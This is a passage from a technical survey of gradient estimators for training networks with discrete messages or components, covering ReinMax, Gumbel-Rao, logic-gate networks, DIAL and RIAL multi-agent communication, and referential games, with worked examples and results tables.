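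Averaging helps more at low temperatures. For the one-bit example at $p=0.5$, full averaging lowers the standard deviation from 0.183 to 0.167 at temperature 1, and from about 0.65 to 0.25 at temperature 0.1. In the paper's own experiments, the gains were sometimes modest, and they were also largest at low temperatures or with small batches.

*GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) builds a programming system on a related idea. A derivative compares the average outcome at $\theta$ with the average at $\theta+\varepsilon$, so GradInf runs the program at both settings with shared random numbers. In nearly every run the two copies make the same choices and contribute nothing, just as a step of 0.01 flipped the one-bit message in only 0.25% of draws. The system therefore fixes the first copy's run and uses its computation on the ways the second could diverge, weighted by their probability.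 The straight-through estimator is a version of this scheme that replaces proper inference with a rough approximation. For the same computing time, GradInf cut the variance up to 16-fold on a simulated network queue and up to 370-fold on problems from finance and biology. Those simulations involve long chains of random events, so the figures are weak evidence about autoencoders.

### ReinMax: two slopes instead of one

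Gumbel-Rao reduces variance. ReinMax, which *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) introduced, reduces the bias of the straight-through method. The starting point is a way of writing the exact gradient in terms of differences in loss between pairs of symbols:

$$\nabla L=\sum_i\sum_j \pi_j\,\big(f(i)-f(j)\big)\,\nabla\pi_i .$$

With a single draw $j$, the receiver gives only the loss and its slope at $j$. The straight-through estimator uses that slope to approximate, to first order, the difference in loss between $j$ and each other symbol $i$.

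In the one-bit example, the true difference $f(1)-f(0)$ is 0.1. The slope is −0.9 at 0 and 1.1 at 1, so neither is a usable estimate alone, but their average is exactly 0.1. Wang and Bui explain this geometrically: the difference in loss equals the area under the slope curve between the two symbols. Straight-through replaces that area with a rectangle as high as the slope at one end. ReinMax replaces it with a trapezium that touches the curve at both ends, which makes it a second-order approximation. A quadratic loss has a straight slope curve, so the trapezium's area is exact.

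ReinMax still runs the receiver only once, so it can't average the two slopes on a single draw. It weights the slope it gets so that the average comes out right over many draws. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, give a compact form of the estimator, which for one bit becomes

$$\hat g_{\text{ReinMax}}=\tfrac12\big[p(1-p)+(b-p)^2\big]f'(b).$$

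The weight is $(1-p)/2$ when $b=1$ and $p/2$ when $b=0$, the same pair that He and Wu's conditions gave. At $p=0.2$, where the straight-through average had the wrong sign, ReinMax returns 0.44 in a fifth of draws and −0.09 in the rest. The average is 0.016, the exact gradient, but the standard deviation is 0.212, compared with 0.128 for straight-through. For the loss $b^3$ the average is still 50% too large, because the derivative of a cubic is not linear.

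Wang and Bui tried other weightings of the two end slopes in three autoencoders and got the best results with about equal weights, as in ReinMax. More elaborate approximations are harder to use. Simpson's rule, the next standard formula for an area, needs the slope halfway between two symbols, at a message the receiver should never get. Another candidate needs second derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation in a large network.

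### What the 2026 autoencoder study measured

In a trained network, ReinMax has substantially higher variance than straight-through. Wang and Bui trained the 12-bit autoencoder for 50 epochs, then drew 1,024 gradient estimates with the weights and images fixed. The standard deviation was 7.400 for ReinMax and 2.733 for straight-through. They then rewrote ReinMax as a combination of two straight-through estimates, one at the sender's real probabilities and the other at a blend of those probabilities with the symbol just drawn. When they replaced the drawn symbol in the blend with the most likely one, the standard deviation fell to 2.873. That version is too biased for training, but the result showed that the blend was the source of the noise.

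Their ReinMax-Rao estimator therefore replaces the noisy term with a Gumbel-Rao estimate. ReinMax-CV keeps the noisy term, subtracts a straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimate as a control variate, and adds back the Gumbel-Rao version to keep the average unchanged.

Wang and Bui measured bias as the cosine similarity between the exact gradient and the mean of 1,024 estimates. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so this measure doesn't capture errors in size. ReinMax had the least bias and the highest variance of the three ReinMax estimators. ReinMax-Rao had the lowest variance and the most bias of the three, but it was still less biased than any of the older methods. ReinMax-CV was between the two on both measures. In theory its bias should equal ReinMax's, and Wang and Bui suspect that a shortcut in the standard Gumbel-Rao code caused the difference.

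They then trained autoencoders from scratch for 160 epochs with six message formats. The loss below is the negative evidence lower bound on images the networks had not trained on. It adds the reconstruction error to a penalty that grows as the sender becomes more certain of its symbols, and lower is better.

| Estimator | 4 symbols from 8 (12 bits) | 24 from 4 (48 bits) | 16 from 8 (48 bits) | 12 from 16 (48 bits) | 8 from 64 (48 bits) | 30 from 10 (100 bits) |
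|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.01 | 113.63 | 114.81 | 114.46 | 115.45 | 136.45 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | 128.72 | 103.80 | 101.37 | 102.71 | 106.03 | 101.74 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 127.62 | 102.88 | 102.07 | 111.28 | 113.71 | 103.97 |
| ReinMax | 127.27 | 102.26 | 100.73 | 100.86 | 103.35 | 100.80 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.60 | 103.31 | 100.74 | 100.32 | 102.76 | 101.01 |
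| ReinMax-CV | 126.63 | 102.45 | 100.16 | 100.57 | 102.96 | 100.49 |

Because plain straight-through is biased, a 100-bit message trained with it worked hardly better than a 12-bit one, although the same 100-bit channel reached a loss of about 101 under four of the other estimators. Among the four formats that carry exactly 48 bits, the choice between ReinMax and straight-through mattered far more than the choice of alphabet.

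The new estimators improve on ReinMax by much less, at most 0.7, and each figure has a reported uncertainty of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. ReinMax was best with the four-symbol alphabet and ReinMax-Rao was best with alphabets of 16 and 64, and Wang and Bui conclude that low variance matters more as the alphabet grows. They also note that ReinMax performs worse than unbiased estimators on simple problems with few dimensions, which fits the same explanation. The estimators that use Gumbel-Rao run about three times slower than the others.

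### Separate temperatures for the two passes

In a straight-through estimator, temperature can control both how randomly the sender picks its symbol in the forward pass and how widely the backward pass spreads the gradient over the symbols the sender did not pick. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (Shah, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate temperature for each pass. A high forward temperature makes the sender try more symbols but makes the gradient noisier. A low backward temperature gives the favoured symbol a strong gradient and the others almost none, so some may never be used.

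In a grid search, the best forward and backward temperatures differed considerably between networks. They were 0.1 and 0.7 for a classifier with layers of binary units, 2.0 and 0.5 for the 12-bit autoencoder, and 0.1 and 2.0 for a logic-gate network. With its best temperatures, the autoencoder used the equivalent of about 7.9 of its eight symbols, while the networks trained with single-temperature methods left many symbols unused.

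The forward temperature also affects deployment. A sender trained at 2.0 draws symbols much more randomly than its scores alone would imply. If the deployed system always sends the highest-scoring symbol, the receiver gets a different distribution of messages than it did in training, even though the training messages were also hard. A forward temperature of 0.1 is close to always picking the top symbol.

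Gourevitch and colleagues use Gaussian noise instead of Gumbel noise. Their method, REDGE, turns the noise into a near-discrete sample in several denoising steps, as image generators do, but it uses an exact formula instead of a trained denoiser. With a single step, it reduces to the straight-through estimator. It matched or beat earlier gradient methods on most of their tests.

### Logic-gate networks: soft in training, hard in use

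A finished logic-gate network does no arithmetic until its last layer, where it counts bits to choose an answer. Each unit takes two bits from the previous layer and outputs one, using one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, such as AND, OR or XOR. Digital hardware can run such a network very efficiently.

Training must choose one of 16 gates for each unit. The standard method gives each unit 16 scores, turns them into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted blend of all 16 gates. A formula extends each gate to numbers between 0 and 1, so AND, for example, becomes the product of its inputs. When training ends, each unit keeps only its highest-scoring gate. This creates the same train-test mismatch as soft messages, although the discrete value here is a choice of component rather than a message about an input.

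Suppose training leaves a unit with a blend of 60% AND and 40% OR. With the inputs 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the unit outputs 0.4 in training. The finished network keeps only the AND gate, so the unit outputs 0. The next layer was trained on 0.4, and its own blends also turn into single gates. Retraining the finished network can't fix this, because logic gates have no weights to adjust.

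Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Discretising their standard blended network, which had 12 layers of 256,000 units, lowered its accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and the gap grew as they added layers. They also found that 49.81% of the network's units had barely changed from their random starting state, mostly in the early layers.

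Their alternative applies straight-through Gumbel-Softmax to the choice of gate, so each unit uses a single gate, chosen with Gumbel noise, in every forward pass. The gap shrank by 98% and stayed small at every depth, and no units remained in their starting state. Training reached the blended network's best discrete accuracy 4.5 times faster, though the blended network was still improving when it hit its 48-hour compute limit. The best accuracy was 57.8%, at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.25 gave 57.3% in about half as many steps, and a temperature of 2 gave 49.0%.

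### Does the noise close the gap?

Yousefi and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the noise. Averaging a function over random shifts of its input raises its value where the function curves upwards, by about half the variance of the shift times the curvature. Gumbel noise has variance $\pi^2/6$. Dividing by the temperature $\tau$ divides the variance by $\tau^2$, so the average loss under noise is approximately

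$$\mathcal L(\mathbf z/\tau)+\frac{\pi^2}{12\,\tau^2}\,\operatorname{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathbf z$ holds the scores and $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all score directions. Minimising this favours flat regions, where moving the scores changes the loss little. Replacing a blend by its top gate is one such move, so it should do less harm. Their measurements fit: the estimated curvature fell as the temperature fell.

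The argument uses an approximation that drops terms of order $1/\tau^3$, which are small when the temperature is high. But the flattening should be strongest at low temperatures such as 0.1, where the dropped terms can be larger than the one the argument relies on.

Kim (2026) tested the explanation in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward* by separating the noise from the hard choice. Four versions of a logic-gate network either blended the gates or picked one in the forward pass, with or without Gumbel noise. The gaps below are in percentage points of accuracy, for six-layer networks classifying black-and-white digits at temperature 2. The last column gives each method's lowest and highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the temperature varied from 0.05 to 2.

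| Forward pass | Gumbel noise | Largest gap during training | Gap at the end | CIFAR-10 accuracy across temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | No | 24 | 0.6 | 50.7–58.2% |
| Blend | Yes | 40 | 2.1 | 52.6–58.0% |
| One gate | No | 0 | 0 | 50.9–58.1% |
| One gate | Yes | 1.1 | 0.0 | 18.9–58.4% |

Noise widened the train-test gap of the blended networks, but choosing a single gate in every pass removed the gap with or without noise. Kim's explanation is that a blended unit can lower the training loss with a mixture of gates even if none of them works well alone, and that noise discourages it from settling on one. A unit that must pick one gate in every pass can't use a mixture.

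That is good evidence that the hard forward pass accounts for most of the reduction in the gap, although these experiments do not rule out a smaller benefit from noise. In Yousefi and colleagues' deeper CIFAR-10 network, adding the hard choice to the noise reduced the gap further but slowed convergence slightly. Kim's largest gaps also occurred at a high temperature and had mostly closed by the end of training. At temperature 1, the blended network without noise never had a gap above 0.1 points.

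The accuracy column is more surprising, because every method reached about 58% at its best temperature, including the ones with large gaps. A hard forward pass made results in use predictable from results in training, but it did not make the network more accurate.

The 18.9% comes from low temperatures, where the backward pass gives nearly all of the gradient to whichever gate the noise selected, so early random choices reinforce themselves. Kim's remedy, CAGE, keeps the backward temperature high while a unit has no dominant gate and lowers it as one emerges. With CAGE, CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed between about 57% and 59% at every setting tested. However, Yousefi and colleagues reached 56.6% at temperature 0.05 without such a remedy, after about 600,000 training steps. Kim's CIFAR-10 runs lasted 60,000 steps on smaller networks, so part of the collapse may be slow learning that a longer run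 would overcome.

Rüttgers et al. (2026), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, attribute the problem to the 16 scores themselves rather than to the noise or the forward pass. Every gate in the list has an exact opposite, as AND has NAND. If a unit gives a gate and its opposite similar weights, their responses to a change in the input cancel, and almost no gradient reaches the layers below. This would explain why so many early units never left their starting state. The paper's more compact set of parameters needs 8.5 times fewer training steps and makes the model four times smaller.

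### Why closing the gap is not enough

A small gap means that the finished network performs like the one in training. It doesn't mean that either of them is good. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, makes this precise by asking how far the finished network falls short of the best possible discrete network. Write $R_{\text{soft}}$ for the expected loss of the trained soft network and $R_{\text{hard}}$ for its loss after each unit keeps its top gate. Stars mark the lowest loss that any soft or any discrete network could reach. Then

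$$R_{\text{hard}}-R^*_{\text{hard}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{soft}}-R^*_{\text{soft}})}_{\text{training gap}}+\underbrace{(R^*_{\text{soft}}-R^*_{\text{hard}})}_{\text{relaxation gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{hard}}-R_{\text{soft}})}_{\text{discretisation gap}}.$$

The training gap is never negative. The relaxation gap is never positive, because a soft network can reproduce any discrete one by putting all its weight on single gates. The discretisation gap, which is the train-test gap of the earlier sections measured as a loss, can have either sign.

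Kim further divides the discretisation gap into a selection gap and a computation gap. The selection gap is the change when a single gate, still using its formula for fractional inputs, replaces the blend of gates. The computation gap is the change when a true Boolean gate then replaces that formula. With inputs of 0.6 and 0.6, the formula for AND gives 0.36, while a Boolean gate that rounds its inputs first gives 1. If the inputs are already bits, the formula and the gate agree, so the computation gap is zero. A hard forward pass can remove only the selection gap.

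Gerlach constructs a case where each unit puts nearly all its weight on one gate, yet the discrete network predicts badly. The network has to predict an outcome that equals 1 in 64% of cases and 0 otherwise, under squared loss, so the best constant prediction is 0.64. It has 100 units, and each one that outputs 1 adds 0.64 to the prediction. Every unit puts 99% of its weight on a gate that always outputs 0 and 1% on a gate that always outputs 1, so the blended outputs give the best prediction, 0.64. Keeping only each unit's highest-weighted gate gives a prediction of 0 and raises the loss by $0.64^2=0.4096$. With more units, the weight each puts on its top gate can be arbitrarily close to 100%, and the loss is the same. The best discrete network has exactly one unit that outputs 1.

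The next table compares this case with two others. In the first, every unit in the same network outputs 0 with certainty. The second is a version of the last section's one-bit sender that trains by sending its probability as the message and settles on a probability of 0.45.

| Case | Training gap | Relaxation gap | Discretisation gap | Shortfall from the best discrete system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
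| 100 units, each 99% certain | 0 | 0 | 0.4096 | 0.4096 |
| 100 units, each fully certain of 0 | 0.4096 | 0 | 0 | 0.4096 |
| One-bit sender at 0.45 | 0 | −0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0 |

The network with no discretisation gap performs as badly as the worst discretised network in the table. The one-bit sender has a large gap but still sends the best discrete message, because its likelier bit, 0, is also the correct one. You therefore can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether a better discrete system exists.

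Gerlach also looked for a better way to decide when a unit is ready to keep a single gate. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a unit's uncertainty was a poor guide to how much fixing it to one gate would change the loss, with rank correlations from 0.02 to 0.45 across layers. A first-order estimate, the slope of the loss times the change in the unit's output, predicted the effect of fixing the top gate much better, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.99. But when Gerlach used the same estimate to choose among all 16 gates, it often picked ones that raised the loss. Switching to the top gate usually changed a unit's output by almost nothing, while the gates with the best estimates changed it a great deal, and first-order estimates are unreliable for large changes. The straight-through estimator has the same weakness, since switching symbols is always a large change.

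Fixing gates partway through training, so that the rest of the network could adapt to them, raised final accuracy. On one small convolutional network, waiting until the end of training to select the top gates gave 64.6%. Fixing units gradually with the first-order test gave 66.3%, and fixing every unit at once after 400,000 of 600,000 steps gave 66.4%. CAGE, which uses hard choices throughout, gave 63.3% on that network, although it beat end-of-training discretisation on the three other networks Gerlach tested.

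## DIAL: agents trained with real-valued messages and deployed with bits

A logic-gate network becomes discrete once, when training ends, but agents that communicate must produce a new discrete message at every step of a task. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jakob Foerster, Yannis Assael, Nando de Freitas and Shimon Whiteson, 2016) gives the first clear case of such agents training with real-valued messages and then working with discrete ones. In its experiments, each agent sees only part of the situation, the team gets one shared reward, and the trained agents can send each other one bit per step. During training in a simulator, real numbers and gradients can pass between them freely.

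Foerster and colleagues compared two training methods on the same network design. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), the agents find useful messages by trial and error. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), gradients flow from the receiver back to the sender.

### RIAL: learning messages from the reward

RIAL treats a message as another action. Each agent is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from step to step. For every action and every possible message, it outputs a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. The agent takes the option with the highest Q-value, except that 5% of the time it picks at random to explore. Training moves the Q-value of the chosen option towards the reward that followed.

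RIAL uses Q-learning rather than the score-function estimator. Like that estimator, it trains on discrete messages, so it has no train-test gap. It also doesn't pass the gradient of the receiver's loss back to the sender. Lazaridou and Baroni call RIAL the "vanilla" model of discrete communication.

Trial and error is slow here because a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. If the receiver doesn't, the sender learns to avoid that message.

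### DIAL: one network in training, separate agents in use

A DIAL agent still has Q-values for its actions, but its message is a list of real numbers, one for each bit. In training, these numbers go straight into the other agent's network at the next step. Backpropagation carries the error in the receiver's Q-values through the message into the sender's weights, so the sender learns which way to move each number, whereas RIAL corrects only the Q-value of the message it sent. DIAL also needs fewer outputs. A four-bit message takes four, while RIAL needs 16 Q-values.

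Between the agents sits the discretise/regularise unit. Let $m$ be the number that the sender outputs for one bit, $s$ the noise level, $\epsilon$ a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid (or logistic) function of the one-bit example. The receiver gets

$$\hat m=\sigma(m+s\,\epsilon)\ \text{in training},\qquad \hat m=1\text{ if }m>0,\text{ otherwise }0,\ \text{in use}.$$

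Suppose $m=1.2$ and $s=2$. If the noise draw during training is $-0.9$, the sum is $1.2-1.8=-0.6$, and the receiver gets 0.35. After deployment, the receiver always gets 1 for the same $m$.

DIAL reparameterises a relaxed message, so its gradient is correct for the noisy soft channel used in training but biased for the thresholded channel used in deployment. Foerster and colleagues did not compare this gradient with the exact one, so the size of the bias in their tasks is unknown.

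The unit is also closely related to Gumbel-Softmax for two symbols, which computes $\sigma((\theta+\ell)/\tau)$. The noise $\ell$ has a standard deviation of about 1.81, which becomes $1.81/\tau$ after division by the temperature. More noise in DIAL therefore corresponds to a lower temperature. A noise level of 2 matches a temperature of about 0.9, and a level of 0.5 matches about 3.6, although the two kinds of noise have slightly different shapes. The temperature limit of 1 that Maddison and colleagues derived for a single bit lies between these two settings.

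### Why noise pushes messages into two clusters

Without noise, the sender can use many values between 0 and 1, as in the four-object example. Noise changes messages in the middle of that range much more than those near the ends, where the logistic curve is almost flat. With $s=2$, an output of $m=0$ reaches the receiver as a value between 0.12 and 0.88 in about two thirds of draws, and an output of $m=10$ reaches it as a value between 0.9997 and 0.99999 equally often.

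If two situations call for different responses, the sender can lower the loss by moving their messages towards opposite ends of the range, so the messages gather in two clusters. Thresholding then changes a message such as 0.9997 to 1, which the receiver has in effect already trained on. Foerster and colleagues observed this clustering in one of their games. Without noise, the sender's outputs stayed centred around zero, and with $s=2$ they split into two groups.

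They also estimated how many values the noisy channel can carry. The logistic function rises from 0.01 to 0.99 over a range of about 10. If the receiver can distinguish two values only when they are six standard deviations apart, then at $s=2$ they must be 12 apart, so about two values fit, one near each end of the range. (The paper's text has "two bits" here, but the arithmetic gives two values, which is one bit.) At $s=0.5$ the spacing is 3, and four values fit. A second estimate, based on the overlap between distributions of received messages, also gave only two distinguishable values at noise levels above 2.

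The estimate is rough because nothing confines the sender's output to that range. At $s=2$, a sender could use −12, 0 and 12, and a receiver that treated everything between 0.0025 and 0.9975 as the middle value would read all three correctly more than 99% of the time. This much noise therefore makes a two-value code the easy one for training to find, but does not strictly limit the channel to one bit.

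### The switch riddle and two digit games

In the switch riddle, a warden picks one prisoner at random each day and takes them to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner can see whether the bulb is on, switch it, and announce that everyone has visited the room. The bulb is the one-bit message. In the version that Foerster and colleagues used, a correct announcement scores 1, a false one scores −1, and a game without an announcement scores 0. The game lasts up to six days with three prisoners and up to ten with four. Four prisoners have $4^{354{,}288}$ possible joint strategies.

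In colour-digit MNIST, each of two agents sees a handwritten digit in red or green, sends one bit, and then picks one of two actions. One part of its reward, plus or minus 2, depends on its action, the colour of its own digit and the parity of its partner's digit. The other part, plus or minus 1, depends on its action, the parity of its own digit and the colour of its partner's. The agents must therefore agree to send either parity or colour, and the part of the reward that depends on the partner's parity is twice as large.

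In multi-step MNIST, each agent sees a grey digit and has to name its partner's digit at the fifth step. Each agent sends one bit per step, and four of those bits arrive before its partner has to answer. The reward comes only at the end, four steps after the first message.

The table gives results for agents that share one set of weights. The agents can still behave differently because each receives its own observations and index number.

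| Game | Messages in use | Noise level in DIAL | RIAL | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch riddle, 3 prisoners | One bit a day, up to 6 days | 2 | Optimal | Optimal, and substantially faster |
| Switch riddle, 4 prisoners | One bit a day, up to 10 days | 2 | Worse than DIAL | Best method, but short of the full-information score |
| Colour-digit MNIST | One bit each way | 2 | Fluctuated among poorer codes | Clearly best |
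| Multi-step MNIST | Four bits each way | 0.5 | Failed to learn | Optimal |

Sharing weights between agents greatly improved results. With four prisoners and separate weights, RIAL did no better than agents that could not communicate, and DIAL did only as well as RIAL did with shared weights. In both digit games, agents needed shared weights to reach the best code.

### A reward that gives the sender no signal

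Foerster and colleagues explain RIAL's trouble in the colour-digit game with a simpler problem. The sender sees a random digit $s_1$, either 0 or 1. The receiver sees another random digit $s_2$, gets a one-bit message, and picks an action $u$, either 1 or 2. Both agents then receive

$$r=(-1)^{s_1+s_2+u}.$$

Changing any one of the three numbers flips the sign of the reward, so the receiver must know $s_1$ to win every time.

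At the start, the message means nothing to the receiver, so wins and losses are equally common whichever message the sender chooses, and the average reward is 0. A Q-value of 0 is already correct for both messages, and RIAL's average error is zero. A score-function estimate would also average to zero, because the reward does not yet depend on the message. At this stage, neither method trains the sender to send different messages for $s_1=0$ and $s_1=1$.

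DIAL's signal is the receiver's error multiplied by the slope of its Q-value with respect to the message, $(Q-r)\,\partial Q/\partial m$. To see why this need not cancel, leave out the noise and the logistic function and suppose that the receiver's random starting weights happen to give $Q=c\,m\,(-1)^{s_2+u}$, where $c$ is a small positive number. Then

$$(Q-r)\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial m}=c^2m-c\,(-1)^{s_1}.$$

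The signal does not depend on the receiver's digit or action, so it is the same in every round with the same $s_1$. Gradient descent moves against it, raising $m$ when $s_1=0$ and lowering $m$ when $s_1=1$, so the sender begins to report its digit. The receiver can then predict the reward better by relying more on the message, so $c$ grows too.

This works because the receiver's response to the message depends on its own digit and action. If its starting weights gave $Q=c\,m$ regardless of digit and action, the average signal would be $c^2m$, which contains no information about $s_1$, and DIAL would be stuck too. A randomly initialised network will usually have a little of the right dependence, but we can't tell from this argument how much it needs. Foerster's doctoral thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), covers the same experiments and presents the problem as a thought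 experiment.

### What the threshold cost

A peer reviewer of the 2016 paper asked whether the mismatch between training and use would hurt performance. The most direct answer is in an appendix. Foerster and colleagues varied the length of multi-step MNIST from two to five steps, so that each agent received between one and four bits, and tried noise levels from 0 to 2. After 50,000 training epochs, they divided the reward with thresholded messages by the reward in training, averaged over three runs. A ratio of 1 means that thresholding did not reduce the reward.

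At a noise level of 0.5, the ratio was about 0.7 with one bit and rose above 1 with four bits. The channel capacity explains the difference. With one hard bit, an agent can name at most two of the ten digits correctly, or 20% of cases. Two bits raise this ceiling to 40%, three to 80% and four to 100%. A soft message that carries more than one bit therefore helps a lot when the agents exchange few messages, but little when they exchange four. If the thresholded one-bit agents reached their 20% ceiling, a ratio of 0.7 implies a training accuracy of about 29%, which corresponds to nearly three usable values per soft message.

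Four bits were enough for the agents to earn the full reward with a binary code, and pushing messages to the ends of their range protected that code from the noise. The ratio can exceed 1 because the noise is absent at deployment.

The agents never learned to treat the channel as a single bit without noise, but they always did with enough of it, even when extra information would have raised their training reward. As in Gerlach's logic-gate example, though, a ratio of 1 does not mean that the agents played well, because noise that kept both from learning anything could also produce that ratio.

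### Raising the noise during training

The right noise level thus depends on the task, and too much noise slows learning. In *Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language*, Jorge, Kågebäck and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid choosing a fixed level by starting with little noise and adding more during training.

Their game is a cooperative version of *Guess Who?* with 24 cartoon faces. One agent sees two or four faces and has to find out which one the other agent holds. It asks a question by sending one word from a small vocabulary, and the other agent answers yes or no. The words and their meanings develop during training, and the agents share no weights. The message unit extends DIAL's from bits to words. During training, it adds Gaussian noise to the word scores and applies a softmax. When deployed, it sends the highest-scoring word.

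Jorge and colleagues found that agents might never learn if constant noise was too high. If it was too low, they did very well in training but badly in testing, because they had packed extra information into the soft messages. The researchers therefore raised the noise level linearly from 0.1 to 1. On the game with four faces and two words, this gave faster learning and a higher final score than constant levels of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The schedule averages 0.55, close to the constant level of 0.5, so the benefit probably came from the order of the noise levels and not the total amount of noise. The comparison covers only one game, with twelve runs for the schedule and five for each constant level.

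The game also has a known limit on the average score. With two faces and two words, the yes-or-no answers can split the 24 faces into at most four groups of six. The second face falls in the same group as the correct one with probability 5/23, and then the agent has to guess, so the best average score is $18/23+\tfrac12\cdot5/23\approx0.89$. The trained agents came close to this, so they were using nearly all of the hard channel's capacity. For four faces and two rounds the same reasoning gives 0.71, but agents could exceed that because a word can change its meaning between the first question and the second.

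### How far the evidence goes

DIAL's results are good evidence that training with a gradient from the receiver can find codes that trial and error misses, particularly when the reward arrives several steps after the message. They do not show that the messages had to be real-valued during training, because a straight-through estimator could also have passed a gradient back while the agents sent bits, and Foerster and colleagues did not test one. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning* (2023) later made that kind of comparison on DIAL's architecture.

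The main tasks also gave soft messages little chance to cause problems, because the agents had little use for more information than the bits could carry. With three prisoners, a newcomer after the second day needs to know only whether one or two others have visited, and the bulb's two positions can show this. Four bits are enough to encode ten digits. In the colour-digit game, a message that carried both parity and colour would earn nothing extra, because the same action determines the sign of both parts of the reward. An agent that knew everything would score 3 when the two parts agreed and 1 when they conflicted, for an average of 2, which the parity code already earns. Only the shortened digit game clearly rewarded extra information, and its agents lost about 30% of their reward at the lower noise level.

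With four prisoners, a newcomer may need to distinguish one, two or three earlier visitors, so a real-valued message could be more useful than the on/off bulb used at deployment. A peer reviewer noted that DIAL fell short of the optimum in this case despite roughly ten times as much training, and doubted that the method would scale to many agents. Part of the shortfall may come from how the optimum is defined, since it assumes full knowledge of who has visited, which one bulb may not be able to convey.

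Later work has not settled how DIAL behaves with longer messages. Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, trained DIAL agents to protect simulated computer networks with one-bit alerts. On the largest network, the agents scored −26.4, against −43.4 for QMix, a method that uses the state of the whole network during training. Longer messages did not improve the results. But receiving a message also let an agent take an extra defensive action, so part of the benefit may have come from receiving any message, whatever its content.

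Foerster also points out that backpropagating through a channel works only if messages have no direct effect on the world. In the card game Hanabi, each hint uses one of a limited number of tokens, and players also learn from each other's moves, so there is no separate channel that could carry real-valued messages during training.

Some later methods keep DIAL's noise but remove the mismatch between training and deployment. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) builds on a scheme in which the sender adds random noise to its number, rounds the result to an integer and transmits it. The receiver generates the same noise from a synchronised random number generator and subtracts it, leaving the original number plus independent noise. The derivative is therefore exactly 1 and the gradient is unbiased, even though the message is an integer in both training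 and deployment.

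## A referential game with sequences of words: reinforcement learning against Gumbel-Softmax

In Havrylov and Titov's referential game, the sender describes a photograph in up to 14 words and the receiver picks it out from a set of 128. The sender has much more to describe than in most of DIAL's games. They tried soft Gumbel-Softmax messages, straight-through Gumbel-Softmax and REINFORCE on this same task, so the three methods can be compared directly.

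### The networks and the loss

The photographs come from Microsoft COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, with more than 74,000 used for training and more than 40,000 for testing. A pretrained image classifier turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which both networks use instead of pixels.

The sender is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with an initial state computed from the target image. At each step it computes a probability for each of the 10,000 words, samples one, and uses it as the next input. It stops when it samples an end marker or reaches the maximum length. The receiver is a second LSTM, which reads the words in order and turns its last state into a vector $g$. Each candidate image $v$ has a vector $f(v)$, and the receiver picks the image with the highest score $s(v)=f(v)\cdot g$.

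With $t$ for the target and $d_1,\dots,d_{127}$ for the distractors, the loss for one message is

$$\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{127}\max\big(0,\;1-s(t)+s(d_k)\big).$$

A distractor adds to the loss unless the target scores at least 1 higher. If the target scores 3.0 and two distractors score 2.4 and 1.5, the first adds 0.4 and the second adds nothing. The receiver has already picked the right image, but training still widens the gap to the closer distractor.

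### Where the 20% went

Communication success fell by up to 20% when hard words replaced soft ones. Havrylov and Titov say this happened because the soft words could carry far more information and the recurrent receiver behaved differently on hard input.

The second cause comes from how an LSTM reads. A soft word that is 55% one word and 41% another gives the receiver an input between the two, which no hard message can reproduce. The LSTM's state after each word affects how it processes the next, so differences can build up over 14 steps. The sender probably has the same problem, since it reads its own previous word. Havrylov and Titov did not measure the two causes separately.

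An experiment by Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, isolates the first cause because each message was a single symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024. The sender saw two handwritten digits and the receiver had to name one of ten classes. The researchers then replaced all the training labels with random ones. A pair can fit random labels only by memorising images, and the two networks can share the memorising only if the channel carries a lot of detail. The pair reached 80% training accuracy within 200 epochs at temperature 10 but stayed well below 20% at temperature 1. With the correct labels, both temperatures gave 98% test accuracy using hard symbols. The extra capacity at temperature 10 therefore did no harm on this task, which needs only $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits.

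The same reasoning may explain the much smaller gap in Mordatch and Abbeel's (2018) *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*. Their agents move around a simulated two-dimensional world, and each has a private goal that may require another agent to go to a landmark or look at it. At every step, an agent can send one of 20 symbols to all the others. The simulator is differentiable, so gradients pass through both the physics and the messages. Mordatch and Abbeel trained on soft messages at temperature 1, without annealing, and drew hard symbols from the same probabilities at test time.

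| Condition | Reward in training | Reward in testing |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | −0.919 | −0.920 |
| Communication | −0.332 | −0.392 |

Communication raised the reward by 0.587 in training and 0.528 in testing, so hard symbols removed about a tenth of the benefit. The agents without communication scored almost the same in both, which suggests that the loss came from the messages and not from a difference between the training and test worlds. The temperature does not explain the small gap, because it was 19 times the limit of $1/(n-1)$ below which Maddison and colleagues proved that soft values cannot cluster in the middle. The gap was small because the agents had few things to say. They needed symbols for landmark colours, actions and one another. Mordatch and Abbeel note that there were few enough concepts for each to have its own symbol, and they also rewarded agents for reusing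 popular symbols, which discouraged synonyms.

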